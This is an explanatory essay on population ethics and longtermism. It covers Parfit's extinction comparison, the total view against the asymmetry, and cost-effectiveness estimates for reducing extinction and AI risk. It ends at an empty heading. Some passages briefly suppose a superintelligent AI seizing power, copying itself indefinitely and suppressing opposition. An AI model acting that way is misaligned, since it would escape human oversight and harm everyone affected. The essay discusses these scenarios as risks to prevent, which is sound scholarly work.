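# How totalist longtermists argue that preventing human extinction, including from AI, deserves priority

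## Why might human extinction be worse than the deaths it causes?

Human extinction would kill everyone alive at the time, and almost any moral theory can explain why that would be terrible. Some philosophers argue that the greater loss would be all the future lives it prevented, because there could be very many of them. Their argument belongs to population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. The argument has become a foundation of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is among the most important moral tasks of the present. Longtermists use it to argue that societies should prioritize preventing catastrophes from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or artificial intelligence (AI).

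### Parfit's three outcomes

The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the 99% war and extinction. He believed that the second difference was "very much greater".

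Parfit thought the step from a war that kills 99% of people to one that kills everyone was worse than the step from peace to the 99% war, because extinction would cut off far more of humanity's possible future. He held this even though the step from peace to the 99% war involves ninety-nine times as many deaths. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole of that possible history were a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. Survivors of the 99% war could still live out the rest of that history. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen (2023) points out that billions of people are going to die even if humanity never goes extinct, many of them horribly and early, and that extinction differs in leaving nobody to survive them.

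Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness minus misery, would object to the vast reduction in possible happiness. Others care little about that sum and value what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called ideal goods: the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world. They would also regret the lost future, because the highest achievements in these areas would come in later centuries. So the judgement about the 99% war does not require a theory on which more happy people make for a better world. But longtermists have mostly adopted such a theory, which lets them calculate how much worse extinction would be.

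Parfit was guessing about what most people believe, and psychologists have since tested his guess. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of his question to 1,251 British and 855 American participants, with 80% killed in the middle case instead of 99%. Among control-group participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% in Britain and 19% in the United States judged the step to extinction the larger one. The change to 80% should, if anything, have made people more likely to agree with Parfit, since the step to extinction then kills a fifth of the world and the survivors have a better chance of rebuilding. A short text about the long future open to survivors raised the figures to 50% and 39%. When the researchers described that future as better than today in every conceivable way, 77% and 67% agreed with Parfit. Much of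 the disagreement seems to depend on whether people are thinking about the future at all, and on how good they expect it to be.

People can agree that extinction would be bad without giving its prevention the priority that longtermists do. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that about two thirds of participants in American and Chinese samples called extinction within the next hundred years a bad outcome. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, so their views are closer to those of Parfit's lovers of ideal goods than to those of his utilitarians. Yet American participants ranked preventing extinction below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American participant put the chance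 of extinction this century at 5%, and would make prevention the very highest priority only if the chance were 30%.

### The total view and its rivals

On the total view, or totalism, one outcome is better than another if the sum of wellbeing over everyone who ever lives in it is greater. If N people ever live in an outcome, and their lifetime wellbeing is w₁, w₂ and so on, the value of the outcome is

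V = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N

The wellbeing scale needs a zero point. Lives above zero are worth living and add to the total, and lives below it subtract from it. A new person with a wellbeing of 50 therefore improves an outcome as much as 50 extra units for someone who already exists. As Mogensen notes, an additional good life also adds the same amount however many people there already are. The ten-thousandth happy generation therefore counts as much as the next one, which gives the future its enormous weight. Strictly, the total includes animals too, but the argument about extinction usually covers only human lives.

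Many people are reluctant to treat new lives this way. Parfit describes a couple who could have a happy child without making themselves or anyone else worse off, and many would say the couple has no moral reason to do so. That response reflects the intuition of neutrality, which holds that adding a person with a good life is in itself neither good nor bad. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarised it in 1973 as being in favour of "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The intuition has some public support. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, near the midpoint of 4.

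Almost no one is neutral about creating miserable lives. In Parfit's other case, a woman knows that any child she has will live for only a few years, in pain that nothing can fully relieve. It would be wrong to conceive that child, mostly because of what the child's life would be like. Combining this judgment with the intuition of neutrality gives the asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life makes things worse but creating a happy life does not make things better.

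People who hold person-affecting views ignore or discount the interests of anyone whose existence depends on the choice being made. They would credit a programme that averts extinction with saving people now alive, but would give it little or no credit for those people's great-grandchildren.

Totalism also has an awkward implication, which Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. For any large population with excellent lives, some far larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. On the total view, two trillion people at a wellbeing of 1 make a better world than ten billion at a wellbeing of 100, because their total wellbeing is two trillion rather than one trillion. Parfit compared such a population to a heap of milk bottles, each containing a single drop, and found the conclusion "very hard to accept". He was therefore resisting the principle that most directly supports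 his verdict on the 99% war. He was still looking for a better principle, which he called Theory X, when he finished the book.

### One extinction, two valuations

Suppose that humanity consists of ten people. If a catastrophe kills them now, each will have had a life with 40 units of wellbeing. If they survive, each will have a life with 80 units, and a thousand more people will live after them, also with 80 units each. Total wellbeing is 80,800 if humanity survives and 400 if it goes extinct. The ten who die lose only 400 of the difference. The other 80,000, more than 99% of the difference, is wellbeing that the thousand later people would have had.

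Someone who accepts the asymmetry gives the thousand later lives no positive value, so extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths it causes, a loss of 400. The two valuations differ by a factor of about two hundred, and they would differ by far more with a realistic estimate of how many people could follow us.

In a slightly worse version of this future, 990 of the thousand later people are as happy as before, and ten have miserable lives at −80 each.

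| Outcome | Total view | Asymmetry, by simple addition |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction now | 400 | 400 |
| Survival, all 1,000 later lives happy | 80,800 | 800 |
| Survival, 990 happy and 10 miserable | 79,200 | 0 |

The ten miserable lives barely affect the comparison on the total view, but on the asymmetry they decide it by simple addition. The 990 happy lives count for nothing, the ten miserable lives cancel everything good in the lives of the present ten people, and extinction comes out better. Six miserable lives in the thousand would be enough for that result on the asymmetry, compared with 503 on the total view.

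The philosopher Nils Holtug made this kind of argument in 2004. Among the billions of people we could cause to exist, a few would surely be miserable, so the asymmetry appears to favour letting the human race die out. Mogensen shows that the argument also needs the premise that something bad and something neutral must add up to something bad. The right-hand column of the table relies on this premise, which people who accept the asymmetry have good reason to doubt.

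His demonstration compares three tiny worlds, here called Alone, Level and Mixed. In Alone, one person, Afryea, has a wellbeing of 5. In Level, Afryea still has 5, and two more people, Beom-seok and Csaba, have 1 each. In Mixed, Afryea has 5, Beom-seok has −1 and Csaba has 5. Mixed seems better than Level, because the same people exist in both and Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. The intuition of neutrality implies that Alone is not better than Level, which only adds two lives worth living. So Alone cannot be better than Mixed, because if it were, it would also be better than Level. Adding a miserable life together with a happy one therefore need not make things worse, even for someone who denies that happy lives make things better.

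The asymmetry removes the 80,000 units that made extinction so much worse than ten deaths, which is enough to damage the longtermist's case. But it does not, on its own, require anyone to welcome extinction.

### Four works on priority

Four later works explain what Parfit's judgement about value might mean for the use of money, careers and political effort.

In his Rutgers University doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Nick Beckstead (2013) argues that what matters most from a global perspective is how our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. He focuses on trajectory changes, which are lasting changes in how well the future goes. Examples include preventing extinction and making a small but persistent improvement in moral values. Beckstead calls his support for the thesis highly speculative and says he does not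 have great confidence in it, but he thinks it could well be true and deserves more credence than thoughtful people give it.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill of Oxford set out to make the argument more rigorous in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). The paper first circulated in 2019, and Oxford University Press reissued it in 2025 in *Essays on Longtermism*. It defends strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. Greaves and MacAskill name Beckstead and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as forerunners. Bostrom argued in 2003 that total utilitarianism implies we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space.

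According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, including a one in ten chance of one from AI, and argues that reducing this risk should be a major global priority. Ord gives several reasons, including the loss of the future and a debt to past generations, which we might repay by passing on what they built.

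MacAskill is also a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how people can do the most good with their resources. In 2022 he published *What We Owe the Future*. The introduction to *William MacAskill on Maximizing Good in the Present and Future*, an interview on the Mindscape podcast, describes the book's thesis as the view that we should make a "substantial effort" to influence the long-term future for the better, which is a milder claim than strong longtermism.

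Not all longtermists who make this argument endorse totalism outright. Beckstead argues from weaker premises, and Greaves and MacAskill adopt totalism temporarily, as one of several "inessential" assumptions. The essay *Puzzles for Everyone* observes that MacAskill's own longtermism is much weaker than total utilitarianism.

### Extinction and existential risk

Ord's one-in-six figure is for existential risk, which covers human extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a permanent dystopia. Parfit's example of a war that kills 99% of people shows why the wider category is useful. Humanity keeps nearly all of its future if the survivors rebuild, but if they never do, it loses most of what Parfit feared extinction would destroy, even though some people are still alive.

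"Humanity" is also a loose term here. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord as saying that he does not mean to exclude other animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*. Beckstead includes any valuable successors, and Greaves and MacAskill allow for non-biological descendants. If worthy successors replaced our species, that would not be the loss these writers have in mind.

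Philosophers have also not settled what an existential catastrophe destroys. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to define it by the loss of potential or by the loss of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. If a war left a flourishing future physically possible but made humanity very unlikely to achieve it, humanity's potential would arguably be intact, but most of the expected value would be lost.

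The distinction between extinction and the wider category matters a good deal for AI. Ord describes the danger of a system that surpasses human intelligence in every respect and has goals at odds with our flourishing. It might kill everyone, or it might leave people alive in a world they could never put right. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suspects that permanent dystopia makes up a larger share of the risk from AI than of the risk from other sources. Someone who accepts the asymmetry may see no loss if happy future generations never exist, but still has strong reason to fear a future full of miserable people.

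## How do they calculate that reducing extinction and AI risk comes first?

Longtermists set priorities by estimating how much the future is worth and multiplying that by how much a given effort would change the chance of that future. The future could be so long that even a tiny change in its probability may outweigh a large benefit to people alive today.

### Beckstead's ten billion years

Beckstead divides history into periods, such as centuries, scores each one for how well it goes, and adds up the scores. The most important of the four assumptions he needs for this is Period Independence, which holds that what one period adds to the value of history as a whole does not depend on other periods. To support it, he imagines world leaders who decide to build an asteroid defence, mostly for the sake of future generations. They then learn that an ancient and now unreachable civilisation planted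 life on Earth, and that its many members had wonderful lives. It would be odd for the leaders to conclude that the defence now matters less because the universe has already contained so much happiness.

Additionality is the assumption that a period in which people exist and have good lives is better than an empty one. Under Temporal Impartiality, the value of a period doesn't depend on its date. If a child treads on broken glass in a forest, the injury is just as bad in 110 years as in ten, whereas discounting wellbeing at 5% a year would make the later injury count as less than a hundredth as bad. Under Risk Neutrality, the value of an uncertain prospect equals its expected value, so a one-in-a-million chance of securing the future is worth a millionth of that future. Beckstead doesn't specify how to score a period, so his premises are weaker than totalism.

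He gives humanity at least a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years. If they do, he gives them at least a 1% chance of settling other planetary systems and lasting until the longest-lived stars burn out, about 100 trillion years from now. The expected length of the future is therefore at least

1% × 1% × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years

Beckstead does not offer these percentages as forecasts. He thinks any figure below 1% would require more certainty about the distant future than anyone has.

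Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then add 10,000 expected years of civilisation. Beckstead compares this with a worldwide improvement that made this century go twice as well. If future centuries are about as good as ours, that improvement is worth one extra century, while the cut in risk is worth a hundred. He thinks a cut of that size is feasible because people have already tracked most of the large asteroids near Earth, shrunk nuclear arsenals and set up disease surveillance.

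Nearly all of the 10 billion expected years come from the one-in-10,000 chance that our descendants settle space. Without that chance, a 1% chance of a billion years gives only 10 million expected years, and a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk adds only ten expected years. Doubling the value of the present century would then be the better choice.

### Lives per hundred dollars

Greaves and MacAskill count lives instead of years, and they add prices. They first define strong longtermism as the claim about value that, in the most important decisions people face today, every near-best option overall is also near-best for the far future, which starts about a century from now, and does much more good then than in the near future. Those decisions are how a society or an individual should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career a person should choose.

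Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for doing good in the near future is handing out insecticide-treated bednets in malarial regions, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. To beat it, a longtermist intervention needs effects that do not fade over the centuries. They therefore look for what they call persistent states, conditions that the world would stay in for an extremely long time once it entered them. Extinction is the clearest case, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. A world controlled by a superintelligent AI could be another, because the AI could copy itself indefinitely and suppress any opposition.

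They use three estimates of the expected number of future lives. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with 10 billion people living in each century. The middle estimate is 10¹⁸, which a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system would contribute by itself. The highest, 10²⁴, is their main estimate. They consider it conservative because even a 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way would contribute 10³² lives.

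For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse. It could come from a system that seizes power, or from a dictator who uses one to make his rule permanent. They also assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending on safety research and policy would prevent at least 1% of these catastrophes. The spending therefore lowers the risk by

0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or one in 100,000

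A billion dollars is ten million lots of $100, so each $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion. Multiplying that reduction by 10²⁴ future lives gives a benefit equal to saving a trillion lives. The smaller estimates of the number of future lives give benefits equal to saving a million lives and 100 lives.

Greaves and MacAskill make similar calculations for detecting the remaining large asteroids and strengthening healthcare against pandemics. Both rank below bednets on the lowest estimate.

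| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

AI safety is the only case that beats bednets in every column, but it also has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, whereas Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. The claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes is their own judgement. But even on the lowest estimate of future lives, AI spending would still be as cost-effective as bednets if it were 4,000 times less effective than they suppose.

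Some of Greaves and MacAskill's inputs are now out of date. They cited a 2018 paper in which 352 AI researchers gave a median risk estimate of 5%, then used a figure fifty times lower. They also reported that Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk, spent under $30 million a year on it. MacAskill writes in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2026) that AI safety has since received much more attention and investment. If the best opportunities were funded first, another $1 billion should now achieve less than it would have in 2021. Greaves and MacAskill call neglect crucial to their argument, and they are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

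Ord's 2020 estimate of the risk from AI, one in ten, is much higher than theirs and is the largest part of his overall estimate of one in six. He put pandemics at one in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at one in 1,000 each. Using his AI figure in the calculation would multiply every number in the top row of the table by a hundred. But *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning to readers that the numbers should only "show the right order of magnitude".

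Ord has not replaced his risk estimates. In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), he judged that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, while some developments had raised pandemic and AI risk and others had lowered them. None of the four risks had changed enough to alter his rounded figures. On AI, he welcomed governments' new interest but worried about the race between technology companies. In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he called the risk "certainly less speculative now", but added that capable researchers still disagree about it.

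### Does a dangerous future have less to lose?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that a high estimate of risk can make preventing catastrophe less urgent. If every later century is as dangerous as this one, humanity will probably not last long even if it survives this century, so surviving it is worth much less than the longtermists suppose.

He starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and each brings the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

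v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like ours. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose a programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later risk. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, counting this century and everything we can expect after it. The programme is therefore worth f × v, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Eliminating it is worth only one century. With a constant 20% risk per century, Beckstead's one-in-a-million cut would add a little over four hours of civilisation instead of 10,000 years.

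Thorstad tries several ways of making the model more favorable to longtermists. If the value of each century grows with the square of time, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is still worth less than five times the value of the present century. If value does not grow, removing a tenth of the risk in every future century at once is worth about half the value of the present century.

The most promising repair is the time of perils hypothesis, which says that risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad assumes a 20% risk in each century of the perilous period and calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, expressed as a multiple of the present century's value.

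| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the danger has to pass quickly, and risk has to stay very low afterwards. Ord hopes for something like this, which he calls existential security, where norms, treaties and institutions keep risk low. Thorstad replies that Ord says little about how humanity would become so much wiser. He takes more seriously Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the worst risks seem to come from new technology. It also assumes that societies allocate resources optimally, which they rarely do.

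Beckstead expects safety for a different reason, which is that a single disaster is unlikely to kill everyone once people live around many stars. His calculation also does not require this outcome to be likely, since he gives the longest future only a one-in-10,000 chance. Someone unsure whether risk will stay high should average over the possibilities, and the safest futures then supply most of the expected value. Thorstad's objection is therefore decisive only for someone nearly certain that risk will stay high. But this reply makes the case depend on a small probability of an enormous good, which raises the problem of fanaticism.

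For AI, the calculation depends heavily on whether AI might itself end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent that can manage every other risk. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote. Greaves and MacAskill's AI scenarios are similar in that whoever or whatever gains control could keep it for as long as civilisation lasts. If such a transition happens only once, the risk during it could be high without ruling out a very long future afterwards.

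### Would humanity recover from a smaller catastrophe?

Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone depends on the survivors eventually rebuilding their numbers. The economists Alexandrie and Eden question whether survivors would do so in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), which became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025. They accept for the sake of argument that more good lives make for a better world, and examine what standard population models imply.

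Alexandrie and Eden suppose that governments care only about people alive now, and spend so that an extra dollar on any risk would save the same expected number of present lives. A longtermist with a small budget should then choose the risks that do the most lasting damage relative to their immediate damage. Alexandrie and Eden measure this by dividing the percentage of all present and future lives lost in a catastrophe by the percentage of present lives lost. Extinction scores 1, because both percentages are 100. A war that kills half the world's people scores close to 0 if the population soon recovers, but 1 if the population stays half as large forever.

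Recovery depends on how many children the survivors have. In a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the population, survivors each have more land and other resources, so they can support larger families until the population returns to its old level. If social norms determine family size, greater wealth makes no difference and the loss is permanent. In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use for modern fertility, scarce workers earn higher wages, so they can afford more children, but they also lose more pay for the time they spend raising them. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, a shock that kills more than about 13% of people eventually lowers the population by an even larger percentage.

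A nuclear war would also destroy factories and cities. If it killed half the people and destroyed half the capital, each survivor would have as much capital to work with as before, so wages and the economic reasons for having children would not change. The population would then stay at half the size it would otherwise have been, so preventing such a war would be as cost-effective as preventing extinction.

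Alexandrie and Eden illustrate the point with an intervention that saves a life with bednets for $5,000 and adds $40,000 of capital, so the world has both more people and enough capital to support them. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the future, $100 spent this way leads to 275 billion extra lives, over a thousand times the figure for pandemic preparedness. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI is still almost four times higher than this. Alexandrie and Eden do not recommend the intervention, and they stress that the calculation requires the Barro-Becker model to hold indefinitely.

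A model of present-day family decisions may not apply to the distant future. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge that cloning or mind uploading could transform reproduction. Resource limits might also return if evolution favours people who want large families, or if AI drives growth until energy or land runs short. Population recovery would then become likely again. Most of the lives in the larger estimates belong to futures with space settlement or digital minds, and today's birth rates are weak evidence about those futures. The objection is stronger against the lowest estimate, which assumes that people stay on Earth. The objection doesn't make extinction less bad, but it suggests that a smaller disaster can also do damage that lasts as long as humanity does.

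### Is extinction the right target?

Beckstead had already argued that the value of the future does not justify focusing only on existential risk. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which tells altruists to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Beckstead objects that a lasting change in values or social norms might make the whole future a hundredth or a thousandth better without averting any catastrophe. Such a trajectory change would be worth less than preventing extinction, but it might be much easier to bring about. He therefore recommends focusing on trajectory changes in general.

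He also leaves open whether working directly on particular risks is the best way to help. In one deliberately speculative calculation, getting through this century's development a year faster leaves slightly less time for a nuclear war to break out, and adds 100 expected years of civilisation. He admits that someone else might calculate a loss of 100 years. Either way, ordinary economic and social progress could greatly affect the far future.

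MacAskill has since developed this line of thought in *Better Futures* (2025), an essay series published by Forethought, the research organisation where he works. The opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, separates Surviving, the probability of avoiding a future of roughly zero value, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we do avoid one. He measures Flourishing as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is then roughly Surviving multiplied by Flourishing.

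He illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future that, if we survive, would be 10% as good as it could be, numbers he describes as close to his own views. The expected value is then 8% of the maximum. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Guaranteeing the best feasible future if we survive would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing every risk to survival.

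These figures compare complete solutions, and nobody knows how to bring about the best feasible future. MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view, and concludes only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. A company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or fund AI safety research on its own, but rules for settling space or for the rights of digital minds may need international agreement. Work on Flourishing might also take years to show results, and superintelligent AI could exist by then. However, far fewer people work on it. MacAskill guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving, partly because most people already want to avoid dying.

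He adds that worlds that need saving from catastrophe may have worse futures than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future 19% as good as the best possible one, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future only 1% as good. If an intervention prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run. The expected quality of the future it saves is then 1.9% of the best possible, compared with an average of 10% across the two worlds.

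Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which following Maxipok leads to the worse option. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. Humanity would be certain of 95% of the future's full value with the government, compared with a 99% chance of all of it without. Under Maxipok, the government is still the right choice, because only the reduction in risk matters. The rule would be safe to follow if almost every possible future were either close to the best or nearly worthless. The essay argues that the future's value could fall between these extremes, because different groups may end up sharing the universe's resources and using them more or less well.

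A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the same argument, replied that most such lasting changes would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, which would make them existential catastrophes too. The dispute is partly about definitions. If an existential catastrophe is any permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, a future stuck at 10% of its possible value qualifies. MacAskill reserves the term for futures worth almost nothing, so he classes the same loss as a failure to flourish.

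The choice of target still affects what people should do about AI. Someone who wants only to avoid a worthless future might concentrate on keeping AI systems from seizing power. MacAskill would also work on preventing a small group of humans from using AI to seize power, and on giving advanced systems good values as well as making them obedient. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* he estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty over how good the future will be, and that most of that third will come from things other than extinction or AI takeover.

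## Why do they reject the asymmetry, and what is left of their case if it holds?

The calculations that favour preventing extinction count the happy lives of later generations as a gain. People who accept the asymmetry do not, so they avoid some extreme demands. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, imagines a future with 10²⁰ flourishing lives. On the total view, replacing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction with a one-in-a-billion chance of that future is worth 100 billion lives. That would justify destroying all the wellbeing of the eight billion people now alive, ten times over. Longtermists who want to keep their priorities must either refute the asymmetry or find reasons for them that are compatible with it.

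### Arguments and their mirror images

A common argument for giving no weight to new happy lives has two premises: one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, and existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. The philosopher John Broome defended the second premise by pointing out that if the person had never existed, that would have been worse for nobody. Together, the premises imply that if a couple has a happy child and nobody else gains or loses, the world is no better.

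Beckstead objects that the same reasoning applies to Parfit's example of a child who would live for a few years in constant pain. If that child never exists, that is better for nobody. By this reasoning, creating the child would make nothing worse, which almost no one believes. The argument supports neutrality about all new lives, happy or miserable, so it cannot support the asymmetry.

Other defenders of the asymmetry argue that a wretched child would be a victim who could justly complain about the outcome, whereas a happy child who never exists has no complaint. Beckstead replies that a happy child would be a beneficiary, whereas a wretched child who never exists is not, and he sees no theoretical reason to count victims but ignore beneficiaries. When the same people exist whatever we do, counting complaints and counting benefits can lead to the same verdicts, so ordinary cases do not favour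 either method.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill generalises the point. He thinks any argument that creating a life of suffering is bad would work equally well to show that creating a flourishing life is good. Magnus Vinding (2022), in *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”*, replies that several arguments support only the claim about suffering. One is that the absence of pleasure is not a problem unless it deprives someone who already exists. Another relies on theories on which happiness is freedom from cravings and frustrations, so no life can be better than an untroubled one. Vinding is right that MacAskill's claim is too sweeping. But Vinding's first argument comes close to restating the asymmetry, and the second requires us to deny that joy is better than contentment.

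Beckstead thinks morality can be about individuals without ignoring new ones. He suggests that an outcome is good only insofar as it is good for particular people who exist in it. On this view, a happy child's life counts in favour of creating the child.

### Beckstead's cases

In Beckstead's case of the Risk-Averse Mother, a woman can choose to have a child with a 99.99% chance of a flourishing life and a 0.01% chance of a life not worth living, or a child certain to have a neutral life. The gamble seems much better. But if good new lives count for nothing and bad ones count in full, the small chance of a bad life is all that matters, so she should choose the neutral life. Similar reasoning implies that a possible child's welfare can only be a reason against having the child.

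In Voluntary Extinction, everyone agrees to have no children, nobody minds, and everyone alive ends up slightly better off. In Mostly Good or Extinction, which resembles Holtug's argument, a few people in an otherwise excellent future have a disease that makes life not worth living. If good new lives count for nothing, extinction is the better outcome in both cases. Beckstead finds this deeply implausible. *Puzzles for Everyone* similarly objects that, on the neutral view, the prospect of utopia is no better than that of a lifeless rock.

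Simon Knutsson, following Christopher Meacham, replies that extinction cases bring in irrelevant intuitions about the value of species, cultures, traditions and knowledge. This is a fair reply to Voluntary Extinction, which people who value what Parfit calls ideal goods would also regret. It has less force against another of Beckstead's cases, in which human explorers find a planet where very happy beings will soon evolve, and destroy it because a few of those beings might have bad lives. The planet has no culture or knowledge yet, although a variety of species could evolve there. The Risk-Averse Mother involves none of these values.

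Beckstead concedes that one case favours his opponents. In Sight or Paid Pregnancy, a philanthropist can restore the sight of ten blind people or pay couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have had. The children would gain sight and everything else in a good life, so a view that counts new people equally seems to favour paying the couples. Beckstead admits that this is hard to believe, but thinks the consequences of discounting new people are even harder to accept. He also denies that people would have a duty to have children, because such a duty would ask a great deal of them and they could probably do more good by giving time or money to charity.

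### Can good lives offset bad ones?

Thomas accepts the asymmetry, but he agrees with Beckstead that a tiny risk of misery should not make it wrong to have a child. He therefore lets good lives offset bad ones without outweighing them. We have no reason to create a happy life, but creating one can cancel our reason not to create a miserable life alongside it. Suppose we could create two people with a wellbeing of 10 and one with −1. If good lives count for nothing, creating all three is wrong. With offsetting, it is permissible but not required.

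Thomas treats chances in the same way, so parents may have a child whose life will be good in expectation. If the Risk-Averse Mother would have the same child either way, his theories require her to take the gamble, because that child stands to gain from it. Beckstead had considered judging new lives by their prospects, but objected that an act must be bad in expectation if it could turn out badly and could not turn out well. That principle is false on Thomas's theories, which rely on a distinction between considerations that can justify an act and those that can require it.

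It is less clear whether good new lives can also make up for harm to people who would exist anyway. Suppose Adam's wellbeing would fall from 10 to 9 so that two more people could live at 9. Hard versions of the asymmetry forbid this, and soft versions permit it. Thomas does not choose between them, but he finds it puzzling that happy lives could justify creating miserable ones without also justifying a small loss to Adam.

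Offsetting handles the case of Mostly Good or Extinction, because the many excellent lives cancel out the few bad ones. But it gives us no reason to ensure survival for the sake of future people. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley describes a case in which there will be no future generations unless one person endures the small pain of scratching a finger. Leaving other values aside, hard views forbid that person to endure the pain, however many wonderful lives are at stake, while soft views permit either choice.

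### Giving new lives a small weight

A possible compromise is to count good new lives at a discount while counting miserable ones in full. Beckstead tests a weight of 5% on a child with a 95% chance of a life at 100 and a 5% chance of a life at −100. The value of creating the child is

0.95 × 100 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.75 − 5 = −0.25

A neutral life would be better, which Beckstead thinks is clearly wrong. By the same calculation, a whole society in which 95% of people flourish would be bad. Discounting miserable lives as well would avoid this result, but it would make creating a child with a miserable life less bad than leaving an existing person in much milder pain.

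Raising the weight to 50% gives a counterintuitive result in one of Parfit's cases. One medical programme treats pregnant women and so prevents a disability in their children. Another advises women to delay conception, so that they have different children without the disability. If each programme leads to a thousand fewer disabled children, they seem equally good, but a 50% weight makes the treatment programme about twice as valuable as the other. A 50% weight would also do little to weaken longtermism, since it would only halve the value of the future.

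Beckstead argues that even if happy future lives got only 1% of their full weight, the far future would still be very important, because so many people could live in it. However, this depends on misery being rare. If miserable lives keep their full weight, the future needs more than a hundred happy lives for every equally miserable one to be worth having.

Vinding cites survey evidence that many people want such a margin. In a 2022 study by Lucius Caviola and colleagues, participants on average thought that a population needed at least three happy people for each unhappy one to be better than no population. In a pilot survey of 172 people that asked about pressing a button to create a new world, the median answer was 100 to one. One of the researchers replied to Vinding that changes in wording that should not have mattered had substantially changed the answers, and warned against drawing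 strong conclusions from any one study.

### The migraine argument

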